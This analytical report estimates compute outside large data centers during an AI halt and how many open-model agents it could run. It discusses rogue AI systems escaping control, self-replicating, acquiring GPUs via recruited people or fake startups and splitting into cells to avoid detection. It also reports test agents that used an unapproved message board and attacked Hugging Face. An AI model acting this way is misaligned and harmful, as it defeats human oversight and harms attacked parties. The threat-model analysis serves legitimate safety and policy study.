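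Lack of spare capacity is a bigger problem for a public service than for an operator who runs only their own agents. Umans' B200 pair produced hardly any more text above 16 sessions, and new requests had to wait. A company with unpredictable demand would need extra nodes that are idle most of the time. An operator who runs only their own agents can choose how many to start, so they need no spare nodes for busy periods.

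## How many accelerators lie outside the large data centers?

A node with eight B300s can run about ten fast Kimi K3 agents, so the capacity that remains available during a halt depends on how many such nodes are outside the large data centers. No public source counts them directly. An estimate has to start from the world total and subtract the holdings that are roughly known, and it becomes less certain at every step.

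### The world total

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running at that point if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The other 4 to 8 million were in transit, at server assemblers, or waiting for a building with enough power. Nvidia had another $21 billion of hardware in inventory, which Epoch AI leaves out of the total. Most of these uninstalled chips presumably had a large buyer waiting, but a halt that covered only running data centers would miss them.

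The total also excludes gaming cards and all Nvidia chips sold before 2022. Epoch AI expects chips to last three to six years, and sales have grown so fast that older ones add little to the world's computing power. Older chips may matter more outside the large data centers. ViaBandwidth (2026), an industry directory, indexes 588 cloud GPU operators. Of these, 294 list the A100, launched in 2020, and 138 still list the V100 from 2017.

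The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring the total to around 60 million by the end of the year. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's latest estimates of ownership shares were for the end of 2025. The ownership figures below therefore describe that date, and the amounts may have doubled or tripled since.

### What the five largest owners leave

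According to Epoch AI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That leaves 5.8 million H100-equivalents for everyone else. On its Substack, Epoch AI gave the share as about two-thirds, which would leave 6.7 million, though it may only have rounded more loosely there.

Epoch AI infers the shares from financial data. Nvidia regularly discloses roughly how much of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the companies, then checks the result for Meta and Microsoft against their capital spending. It also adds 3 to 6% to the chip counts of the largest buyers, because they pay less per server.

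CoreWeave's GPU count is easier to estimate because the company publishes its power capacity. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU including the rest of the server equipment. With higher figures for newer chips, the 850 megawatts it had at the end of 2025 would power about 497,000 GPUs, equivalent to 781,000 H100s. Chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed bring the total to about 852,000. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the running GPUs should have earned $4.9 billion in rent in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

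Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world total at just over 5%.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 20 million | 12 to 16 million running |
| All owners except the five largest | 5.8 million | 6.7 million if the five own two-thirds |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.05 million | no breakdown by company |
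| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 0.81 to 0.87 million |
| xAI | 0.55 million | probably somewhat low |
| Tesla | 0.12 million | its own figure, for September 2025 |
| Everyone else | 3.2 million | 4.1 million if the five own two-thirds |

Epoch AI also estimates that roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power belongs to owners it can't break down. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales at over 13 million H100-equivalents, so that quarter is about 3.3 million. The two results agree well but are not independent, because both use the same sales estimates.

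Some of the 3.2 million is probably in China. Epoch AI estimates that buyers there smuggled in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. It assumes that none of these chips came from sales credited to the largest customers, so they would all fall under "everyone else" and, at the high end, make up half of that category.

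Sales to state-backed projects outside the United States made up 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. Nvidia probably sold 8 or 9 million H100-equivalents that year, so these projects may have received around 1.3 million. Neoclouds own many of these chips, so subtracting both the projects and the neoclouds from the remainder would count those chips twice.

Epoch AI says that neoclouds other than CoreWeave may own most of the remaining Nvidia chips. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If both claims are right, those 15 together have less than 0.85 million H100-equivalents, and at least another 0.8 million must belong to neoclouds that are smaller or based elsewhere. But CoreWeave has an interest in looking dominant, and the comparison may be based on something other than chips.

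### Large buildings with other owners

Most chips that don't belong to the five largest owners are still in large, well-known buildings. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index* lists named clusters of Nvidia chips as of 1 October 2026. The table leaves out clusters that the five companies own and those marked as announced or still being installed.

| Size | Entries | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus 1 and 2 | 2 sites | 780,000 |
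| Others with 10,000 or more | 11 | about 267,000 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 33 | about 119,000 |
| 100 to 999 | 10 | about 4,500 |
| Under 100 | 2 | 88 |

Two sites in the Memphis area have twice as many chips as all the other entries combined, though the figure for one of them, Colossus 2, comes from a post by Elon Musk. The middle of the list includes Germany's JUPITER supercomputer with 23,536 chips, the University of Bristol's Isambard-AI with 5,448, the trading firm Jane Street with 4,032 and the drug company Eli Lilly with 1,016. None of these is hidden, and several owners published the numbers themselves.

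The largest AI companies also rent many chips. Anthropic rents Colossus 1. Microsoft is one of the customers of Lambda's 10,000-chip cluster and of the neocloud Nscale's site in Portugal, which has over 12,600 chips. Meta has signed contracts worth $35.2 billion with CoreWeave and up to $27 billion with Nebius. Epoch AI counts all such chips under their owners, so the neoclouds' share overstates what a small customer could rent.

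According to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, the largest deals cover roughly 100,000 GPUs each and often reserve a whole site for one customer. SemiAnalysis found that the neoclouds it rates most highly signed nearly $400 billion in future business between March and November 2025. The rest of the market also has little spare capacity. The hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from about $1.95 to $2.65 between May 2025 and May 2026.

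A halt could change this quickly. If Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped using the chips they rent, the neoclouds would have many idle accelerators and large debts. They would have a strong incentive to find new customers, probably at much lower prices, so it matters whether a halt binds the owners of chips or only the companies that train and run the most advanced models.

### Announced chips and installed chips

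Announcements can make the remainder look much larger than it is. HUMAIN, a Saudi company, plans up to 600,000 chips, but its first phase has 18,000. South Korea's government and companies announced 260,000, while the Korean clusters that the State of AI Report lists as running have about 15,000. Yotta, an Indian cloud company, had 8,192 H100s running in November 2025 and another 10,240 chips on order. Nobody has confirmed that the chips on order were installed.

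Press reports can be wrong too. The index used to include a plan for 36,000 GB200 chips at Aolani Cloud in Malaysia. It dropped the entry after the company announced that 22,000 new GPUs in early 2027 would bring its total to just over 48,000. That implies the company has about 26,000 chips of all types today.

In Europe, the think tank interface describes a network of 19 public "AI Factories" with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, or at most 475,000 in total. The actual systems are often much smaller. Stuttgart is planning 860 chips (roughly 2,200 H100-equivalents) and Linköping in Sweden 400 (roughly 1,000). The EU's planned "gigafactories", with at least 100,000 each, would count as large data centers.

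### Clusters below a thousand chips

Public data on small clusters are very poor. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), one of the main ones, excluded clusters below a minimum size, which rose from under 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 to 2,000 in March 2025. It also captured only 22.8% of the chips at CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, even though CoreWeave's clusters are mostly large. A chip's absence from the dataset is therefore little evidence that the chip is in a small cluster.

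The Compute Index has no such minimum, but few owners announce a cluster of 50 chips. In addition, some of the index's small entries are parts of larger sites. The Swiss supercomputer Alps, for example, has 576 A100s next to 10,752 newer chips.

Several rough methods give a range for the computing power in clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips. In the index, these clusters hold about 1.2% of the chips outside Colossus. Applying that share to the 3.2 million H100-equivalents gives about 38,000. This estimate is almost certainly too low, because small clusters are the most likely to be missing from the index.

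Another method extends the pattern among the larger clusters. Leaving out Colossus, clusters of 1,000 to 9,999 chips have about $r = 0.45$ times as many chips in total as clusters of 10,000 or more. If the total shrank by the same factor with every further tenfold drop in size, the shares would be

$$\text{share below 1,000 chips} = r^2 \approx 20\%, \qquad \text{share below 100 chips} = r^3 \approx 9\%$$

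or about 640,000 and 290,000 H100-equivalents. There is no strong reason why the pattern should continue, and if the index also misses many medium-sized clusters, the true shares could be even higher.

A third estimate uses the number of cloud companies. If 400 of the 588 operators in the directory each owned 500 H100-equivalents, they would have 200,000 in total. Both the 400 and the 500 are guesses, and the estimate leaves out companies and universities that don't rent out their chips.

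SemiAnalysis believed that the providers in its first rating, in March 2025, had 90% of all rental GPUs. If about half of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents are for rent, the unrated providers have around a million. Some of those providers will have clusters well above 1,000 chips, so a million is probably too high an estimate for the number of chips in small clusters.

A reasonable central guess is that clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips hold 300,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a plausible range from 100,000 to a million. Perhaps a third of that is in clusters of fewer than 100 chips, or a dozen nodes at most. The central figure would be 1.5% of the world total.

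Individuals own very little of the computing power outside the large data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit of 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. According to the notes to a similar draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for a halt, very few individuals own more than that, and few chips would remain unaccounted for once governments had catalogued the clusters. Both claims are plausible, but the notes give no count to support them, and both make the treaty look easier to enforce.

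If owners have weeks of warning before a halt, they could also break up their clusters, so the distribution of sizes could differ from today's. An owner with 2,000 chips, for example, could unplug the servers and sell them to 250 buyers, one node each.

### Marketplaces and token networks

Marketplaces add very few data-center chips to this estimate, because most of the chips they list belong to operators already counted in the remainder. A neocloud can offer its idle servers on several platforms at once, and a reseller can offer servers it doesn't own, so adding up the platforms' figures would count some machines two or three times. The directory's 588 operators include resellers and marketplaces, which helps explain why it lists so many more than the 209 providers SemiAnalysis tracked in late 2025.

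Claimed counts can also mean different things. A platform may report every machine that has ever registered, the machines online today, or the machines a customer could rent right now. Only the last count is useful to someone who needs hardware during a halt. If a network pays owners in cryptocurrency tokens just for connecting a GPU, they can profit by registering an idle one, registering the same one twice, or using software to imitate one that doesn't exist. A network can limit this by giving each machine work that only a real card of the claimed type could finish in time.

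Completed work is therefore better evidence than registrations. Prime Intellect checked the output of the 1,253 GPUs in its SYNTHETIC-2 run, which included 92 eight-chip nodes of H100s or H200s. This total covers only the GPUs that one well-publicized project attracted, not all that were available, and it is not an upper limit. It is still a useful reference point for judging claims that a single network has hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

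Marketplaces also offer gaming cards, which Epoch AI does not count. In the directory, 158 operators list the RTX 4090, compared with 101 for the B300.

### Gaming cards, workstations and desktops

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that data-center AI chips were less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022. Most of the rest, such as phone and laptop processors, are useless for running a frontier-scale model. One layer of K3 takes 16.8 GB, so a gaming card needs about 24 GB of memory to hold a layer with some room for caches.

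Cards of that size have been on sale for years, including the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090 and a few from AMD. They are among the most expensive gaming cards, so they make up a small share of sales, but there are very likely millions of them. The rest of this estimate assumes 5 million to give a sense of scale. That figure is not based on a count and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

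Five million cards with 24 GB each would have 120 million GB (120 petabytes) of memory. If they were all RTX 4090s, each with about a third of an H100's peak arithmetic speed, they would add up to roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is more than five times the central guess for clusters below 1,000 chips.

Workstation cards and large-memory desktops are harder to estimate, but they probably number in the hundreds of thousands at most. Every 100,000 RTX PRO 6000 cards would add 9.6 petabytes of memory and about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Every 100,000 DGX Sparks would add 12.8 petabytes of memory but only about 12,000 H100-equivalents.

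### Memory and computing power

The H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to how much memory the remaining chips have. The next table compares chips by the manufacturers' published specifications.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| H200 | 1 | 141 GB | 141 GB |
| B300 | about 2.3 | 288 GB | 125 GB |
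| A100 | 0.32 | 80 GB | 250 GB |
| H20 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 640 GB |
| RTX 4090 | 0.33 | 24 GB | 72 GB |
| DGX Spark | about 0.12 | 128 GB | about 1,000 GB |
| Mac Studio, withdrawn version | under 0.03 | 512 GB | over 17,000 GB |

The H100 and H200 count the same by computing power, although eight H200s can hold DeepSeek V4 Pro and eight H100s can't. Among data-center chips, the H20 has the most memory for its computing power. Nvidia designed it for China under American export rules that limited computing power, so it computes slowly but has more memory than an H100. Chinese companies therefore have a larger share of the world's capacity to run models than of its computing power, of which they have 5%.

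The mix of chips could make a large difference to the total memory in the long tail. The 300,000 H100-equivalents in small clusters would have 24 petabytes of memory if they were all H100s, but 75 petabytes if they were all A100s, because it would take about 940,000 A100s to match the same computing power. The mix is unknown, but small operators probably have a larger share of old chips than the largest clouds do, so an average of about 100 GB per H100-equivalent is fair for the larger owners but may be too low for the smaller ones.

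Total memory can also be a misleading measure, because it ignores the connections between machines. With one layer per card, 5 million gaming cards could in theory hold more than 50,000 copies of K3. But each copy would need 93 machines to stay online together, and would generate less than half a token per second for one user over the internet. The small clusters have perhaps a quarter as much memory, but they can use it at full speed.

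### The tiers

The last table combines these estimates for the end of 2025. It assumes about 1.6 H100-equivalents per chip for large owners, as in CoreWeave's fleet, and 1 per chip for small clusters, which probably have older chips. "Other owners" includes smuggled chips in China. Chips on marketplaces are in the rows for their owners.

| Tier | H100-equivalents | Chips | Memory | Links | Confidence |
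|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla | 1.5 million | about 1 million | about 150 PB | fast throughout | fairly high |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.05 million | probably over 1 million | probably over 100 PB | mostly fast | moderate for computing power, low for memory |
| Other owners, clusters of 1,000 chips or more | about 2.9 million | about 1.8 million | about 290 PB | mostly fast | low |
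| Clusters of 100 to 999 chips | 200,000 (70,000 to 700,000) | about 200,000 | about 20 PB | fast in a node, often fast between nodes | very low |
| Clusters under 100 chips | 100,000 (30,000 to 300,000) | about 100,000 | about 10 PB | fast in a good node, varied between nodes | very low |
| Gaming cards with 24 GB or more | up to 1.7 million | 5 million (assumed) | 120 PB | home internet | very low |
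| Workstation cards and large-memory desktops | probably under 200,000 | hundreds of thousands at most (guess) | tens of PB | office or home network | very low |

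## How many AI agents could that capacity run?

Chips outside the large data centers add agents only where enough of them sit together to hold a complete model. For a model of Kimi K3's size, the number of agents working at once is

$$\text{agents} = \frac{H \times g}{h} \times s \times u$$

Here $H$ is the computing power that keeps running, in H100-equivalents, and $g$ is the share of it in groups with enough memory and fast enough links for K3. Each copy of the model uses $h$ H100-equivalents and serves $s$ agents at once, and $u$ is the share of time that a copy is running.

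One percent of the computing power not held by the five largest owners is about 58,000 H100-equivalents. If these were all actual H100s in groups of 32, the four-node setup in SGLang's guide, they could run about 1,800 copies of K3. At ten agents per copy, that is about 18,000 agents. A realistic figure is lower, because this estimate assumes that every chip has suitable chips nearby to group with and that no group ever stops running.

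The formula slightly underestimates capacity because it counts badly grouped chips as zero, though they could still run K3 slowly or a smaller model.

### How much a working agent uses

An agent spends much of its time waiting for tools, so the number of agents one copy of the model can serve depends on how often they call it. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzes logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. On average, an agent made 8.8 model calls in 4.3 minutes to complete a request, which is one call every 29 seconds, or about 120 an hour. The agents wrote 187 million tokens in 357,000 calls, or 523 per call. An agent at work therefore writes about 64,000 tokens an hour, an average of 18 a second including the time it spends waiting.

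A second source gives a similar figure for a different mix of work. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two weeks of requests on a commercial platform that runs agents on open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. When an agent makes a series of tool calls by itself, the median time from the start of one model call to the start of the next is 8.3 seconds, and the median output per call is 188 tokens. Combining these medians gives a rough estimate of 80,000 tokens an hour per agent.

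Agents read far more than they write. The median call in Zhu and colleagues' logs used 119,000 tokens that were already in the cache and added 875 new ones. The context usually grew by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens per call, so an agent that never paused would add around 220,000 tokens an hour. Its context would pass 100,000 tokens in half an hour and reach a million-token limit in four or five hours. Before the context fills, the agent's software replaces it with a short summary, which then grows again. Zhu and colleagues found at least one such summary in about a tenth of the sessions.

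Memory is not the main limit for K3. A session of 150,000 tokens takes about 4.5 GB, and a group of 32 H100s has around 1,000 GB left after loading the weights. That is enough for far more sessions than the group could serve at a useful speed.

The node tests fit these rates fairly well. Ten fast agents on a B300 node together generate about 150 tokens a second, or 15 each, close to the 18 in the developers' logs. In LMSYS's test with 48 sessions, the node generated 541 tokens a second, enough for about 30 agents at the developers' pace. So ten agents per copy is a cautious figure, and fifty is possible only if each works more slowly than today's commercial agents.

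These tests used B300s. In theory, 32 H100s read memory faster than eight B300s (about 107 terabytes a second against 64), but they lose time sending data between four nodes, and engineers have put less work into running K3 on them. The estimates below assume that these effects roughly cancel out, which is a guess made without agent tests of K3 on H100s.

### Three cases

The middle case uses the 58,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that half of them are in suitable groups. In the low case, only a tenth as much hardware keeps running, and operators follow Moonshot's recommendation of 64 chips per copy. In the high case, every cluster of fewer than 1,000 chips keeps running, almost entirely on B300 nodes, and operators accept slow agents. The last column shows the middle-case result when only one assumption changes.

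| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Agents if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents that keep running | 5,800 | 58,000 | 300,000 | 725 to 37,500 |
| Share in suitable groups | 25% | 50% | 90% | 3,600 to 13,000 |
| H100-equivalents per copy | 64 | 32 | 18 | 3,600 to 13,000 |
| Agents per copy | 5 | 10 | 50 | 3,600 to 36,000 |
| Share of time running | 50% | 80% | 95% | 4,500 to 8,600 |
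| Agents with all assumptions combined | about 60 | about 7,200 | about 700,000 | |

The amount of hardware that escapes the halt matters most, changing the answer by a factor of about 50. It depends more on who complies and how well governments enforce the rules than on anything technical. The number of agents per copy matters next most, changing the answer by a factor of ten. Downtime hardly matters, even if operators occasionally have to move their servers to avoid discovery.

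The high and low cases are much less likely than the middle one. The high case unrealistically assumes that almost every small owner has the newest chips, and the low case combines a strict halt with poor results in everything else. A range from several hundred to a few tens of thousands of agents is more plausible. Because the world's chip stock has grown since the end of 2025, the middle case could be two or three times as high by the end of 2026.

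Using a smaller model would also increase the number of agents. Each node can run about twelve times as many agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro as with K3, a larger effect than that of any assumption in the table except the amount of hardware.

Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 run provides a check on the low end. It attracted 736 H100s and H200s in complete eight-chip nodes. If those nodes had been located together in suitable groups, they could have held 23 to 46 copies of K3, enough for 230 to 460 agents at ten per copy. Prime Intellect gathered them openly, with no halt in force. An illegal operator would have to be more discreet, but could also pay more.

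### How this compares with real fleets

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. About 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board over seven days, and 700 of them joined the attack. They may not all have been running at the same time.

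Running 1,200 K3 agents at ten per node would take 120 nodes of eight B300s, which would cost about $98,000 a day at the October retail price of $34 per node-hour. At fifty slow agents per node, it would take 24 nodes and cost about $20,000 a day. In the middle case, the long tail could run a fleet six times as large as the one in the incident. This comparison covers only the number of agents, and K3 may be less capable than the models OpenAI was testing.

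Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Running that many K3 agents at ten per node would take 24,000 B300s, or about 55,000 H100-equivalents. The middle case has about a quarter of that capacity.

The gap may be smaller when measured by work done. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's monitoring system analyzed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If those decisions came from the same 30,000 agents, each made about 45 an hour. The coding agents in Zhu and colleagues' logs made about 150 tool calls an hour while working on a request. If a decision is roughly the same as a tool call, Anthropic's 30,000 agents did about as much work as 9,000 agents that never waited for a person.

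*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also found long waits in a day of activity from three commercial applications, including a coding agent with about 35,000 sessions. Sessions spent far more time idle, with their context saved, than working. A company that counts open sessions will therefore report many more agents than one that counts only busy sessions. An illegal operator could also inflate its count by moving idle agents' caches to ordinary memory, without getting any more work done.

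The hardware in the middle case is similar in scale to that of a real business, Zheng and colleagues' platform, which runs more than 1,000 copies of its models on more than 10,000 GPUs. The middle case runs about 900 copies on 29,000 H100s. Each copy takes more GPUs because K3 is larger than most of the models on that platform and H100s have less memory than newer chips.

Agents that do AI research need extra hardware for their experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 project in which nine agents worked on an AI safety problem for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. That is around $22 per agent-hour, compared with $3.40 for a fast K3 agent on a rented B300 node. Claude probably costs more to run than K3, but the experiments presumably account for part of the difference. If research agents during a halt needed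 about 6.5 times as many chips, in line with that cost ratio, the middle case would shrink from 7,200 agents to about 1,100.

The same project suggests that a small number of agents can be enough for some kinds of work. The nine agents closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But this was one problem, and Anthropic both chose it and reported the result, so it doesn't show that nine agents can replace a laboratory.

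### A service for hundreds of millions of people

At OpenAI's ratio of users to inference chips, a service for 300 million people would need about 255,000 H100-equivalents. Small operators without large racks might need three times as many, or around 750,000. That is two and a half times the central guess for the total in all clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips.

The middle case could serve around nine million people by the same calculation. That would be a sizable business but would replace only about 1% of what OpenAI alone provided.

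Human customers also use the chips less fully than agents that work through the night. On Zheng and colleagues' platform, requests on weekday nights fell to 18% of their daytime level, while the GPUs still drew 80% of their daytime power. And a service for millions of strangers is easy for the authorities to find, because its customers have to be able to find it.

### Would a few thousand agents matter?

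The most worrying operator might be an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, copies itself onto new hardware and earns the money to pay for it. METR analyzed this threat in 2024 and found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents. Researchers debated a similar question that year on LessWrong, an online forum with many posts on AI safety.

The exchange began when Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, called for a treaty to stop such systems from spreading. Segerie thought the danger was being neglected and feared the world was nearing a point of no return.

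Richard Ngo, a researcher who has since left OpenAI, disagreed in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, arguing that rogue agents would operate on the fringes of society and constantly have to evade attempts to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories improve their models, with far less computing power. Adding more agents would not solve this, because a larger group would be easier to detect. He thinks governments would struggle to stop the agents from making money through crime but could fairly easily stop them from spending it on computing.

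The costs support Ngo's expectation that the authorities would have many ways of finding a group that uses millions of dollars of computing. At the May 2026 price of $2.65 per H100-hour, the middle case would cost about $1.8 million a day. Even 1,200 slow agents on B300s would cost about $7 million a year.

Hjalmar Wijk, another participant, thought that shutting down every rogue operation could still be very hard. Rogue agents would need to get GPUs, keep them running and avoid the police, and Wijk saw ways to do each without superhuman ability. They could recruit people to buy cards in shops or set up fake startups to order servers. They could also split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, so that finding one would not expose the rest. A copy of K3 on 32 H100s costs about $2,000 a day to rent and, at CoreWeave's average power use per GPU, draws about 47 kilowatts. A real startup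 could easily have the same bills, so the 900 copies in the middle case would be much less conspicuous if each appeared to be a separate customer than if they all belonged to one.

Wijk nevertheless agreed with Ngo that rogue agents would be a minor force compared with the leading companies. He did not claim that they could get even 5% of the world's GPUs, and he thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply. With the middle case's other assumptions, though, 5% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would run about 125,000 K3 agents, and 0.1% would run 2,500. Ngo and Wijk's view is therefore compatible with METR's claim that the population of rogue agents could be large.

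Donald Hobson suggested that rogue agents, if they were good enough at hacking, could steal more computing power than the laboratories have, perhaps over 90% of the internet. But most machines on the internet are phones, home computers and ordinary servers, which can't run K3 at a useful speed even in large numbers. Accelerators in data centers would be worth stealing, but a halt that shut down the large data centers would remove the best targets.

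### When the lawful competitors stop

A pause only on training new models, like the one Amodei announced, would leave millions of lawful agents running. Ngo's argument that rogue agents would be outcompeted would still mostly apply, although the laboratories would improve their models more slowly. If a halt also stopped lawful companies from running advanced models, much of that argument would no longer hold.

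Segerie pointed out in reply to Ngo that rogue systems could keep developing while the laboratories paused. They would no longer need to keep pace with anyone, so even slow progress would eventually put them ahead. Training DeepSeek V4 Pro's 49 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about $10^{25}$ operations. One cluster of 1,000 H100s would need nearly four months at peak speed, or more than nine months at a more realistic 40% of peak. These figures leave out the failed experiments before the final run. A nine-month run on so few chips would be far too slow in a race with the laboratories, but not in a halt that lasts for years.

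An agent that rents its own hardware has to earn about $3.40 an hour to cover the rent if it runs fast, or about $0.70 if it shares a node with 49 others. While large clouds can offer the same work for a fifth of the cost, few customers have a reason to buy it from a rogue agent. If the lawful services closed, customers who still wanted the work might pay much more, and neoclouds with idle chips might lower their rents. An illegal company run by people would benefit in the same way, and it would already have bank accounts and a legal identity.

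Ngo answered that a world able to pause AI development could also easily hold back rogue agents. This is a strong point because governments would need many of the same powers for both, such as knowing who owns and who rents accelerators. Ryan Greenblatt, who later wrote up the Hugging Face inquiry, thought Ngo was probably right, but with only about 60% confidence. He estimated that powerful AI systems already operating outside human control might make a serious attempt to slow AI development 20% less likely to succeed. Greenblatt doubted that governments could easily stop people from renting eight-chip H100 servers, and guessed that a model with 5 TB of weights would need 8 to 12 of them. K3 needs only four, so governments would have to notice even smaller orders than he assumed.

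A halt on running models could also weaken the defense. Greenblatt noted that the laboratories would have vast amounts of skilled AI labor too, and was unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. If the halt covered the defenders' agents, human security teams might have to deal with several thousand K3 agents without AI help. A government could avoid this by exempting some systems for defense, but it would then have to keep some large data centers running and guard them closely.

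## Which dangerous models could small operators load, and would smaller ones do?

The agent counts so far assume Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download. But the models that worry their developers most are closed. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, the first of its models to reach that level, and it does not publish the weights. Small operators could run Astra only if its weights leaked or someone stole them. They would then probably be able to get enough hardware, because even a model with 5 TB of weights fits on three B300 nodes.

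A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that the success of a cyberattack can depend heavily on which model is used. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that three OpenAI models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern defenses and no deliberate weak point. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73 million tokens.

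At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for ten agents on eight B300s, a K3 agent on a rented node could process those 73 million tokens in about four hours for $14 in rent, if AISI's count also includes cached input. So a small operator has enough hardware for such an attack but may not have a good enough model.

The conditions were easier than they would be in a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The results are still good evidence of a large difference between models released only months apart.

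### How far open models trail

Researchers usually measure how far an open model trails closed ones by counting the months between its release and that of the first closed model to reach the same score. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, the best open models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

That was a gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points would normally take seven months. Closed models probably improved unusually fast in early 2026.

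CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, estimated a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Nearly doubling Epoch AI's estimate of four months would bring it close to CAISI's. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because to keep their questions secret, evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly.

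Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking ability range from four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. Lyptus Research, whose work is described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index of cyber tests, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives a second US government estimate. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

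| Estimate | Open model | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | long simulated attacks | just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | open models in general | length of tasks | 5.7 months |
| US government | GLM-5.3 | cyber tests | about 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |

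AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed. The two estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by two or three months, and the other figures are probably uncertain by about as much.

### Independent tests of dangerous abilities

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability, because closed models sometimes improve in jumps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. K3 had not caught up by July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table shows the main results. The leading models' ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

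| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score, which counts partial progress | 32% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench flaws that the model turned into full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones", average progress | step 17 of 32 | step 28.5 of 32 |
| "The Last Ones", completed attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has initial access. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on two tests. ExploitBench uses real flaws in the engine that runs web page code in the Chrome browser, and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on it. "The Last Ones" is an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of it on average.

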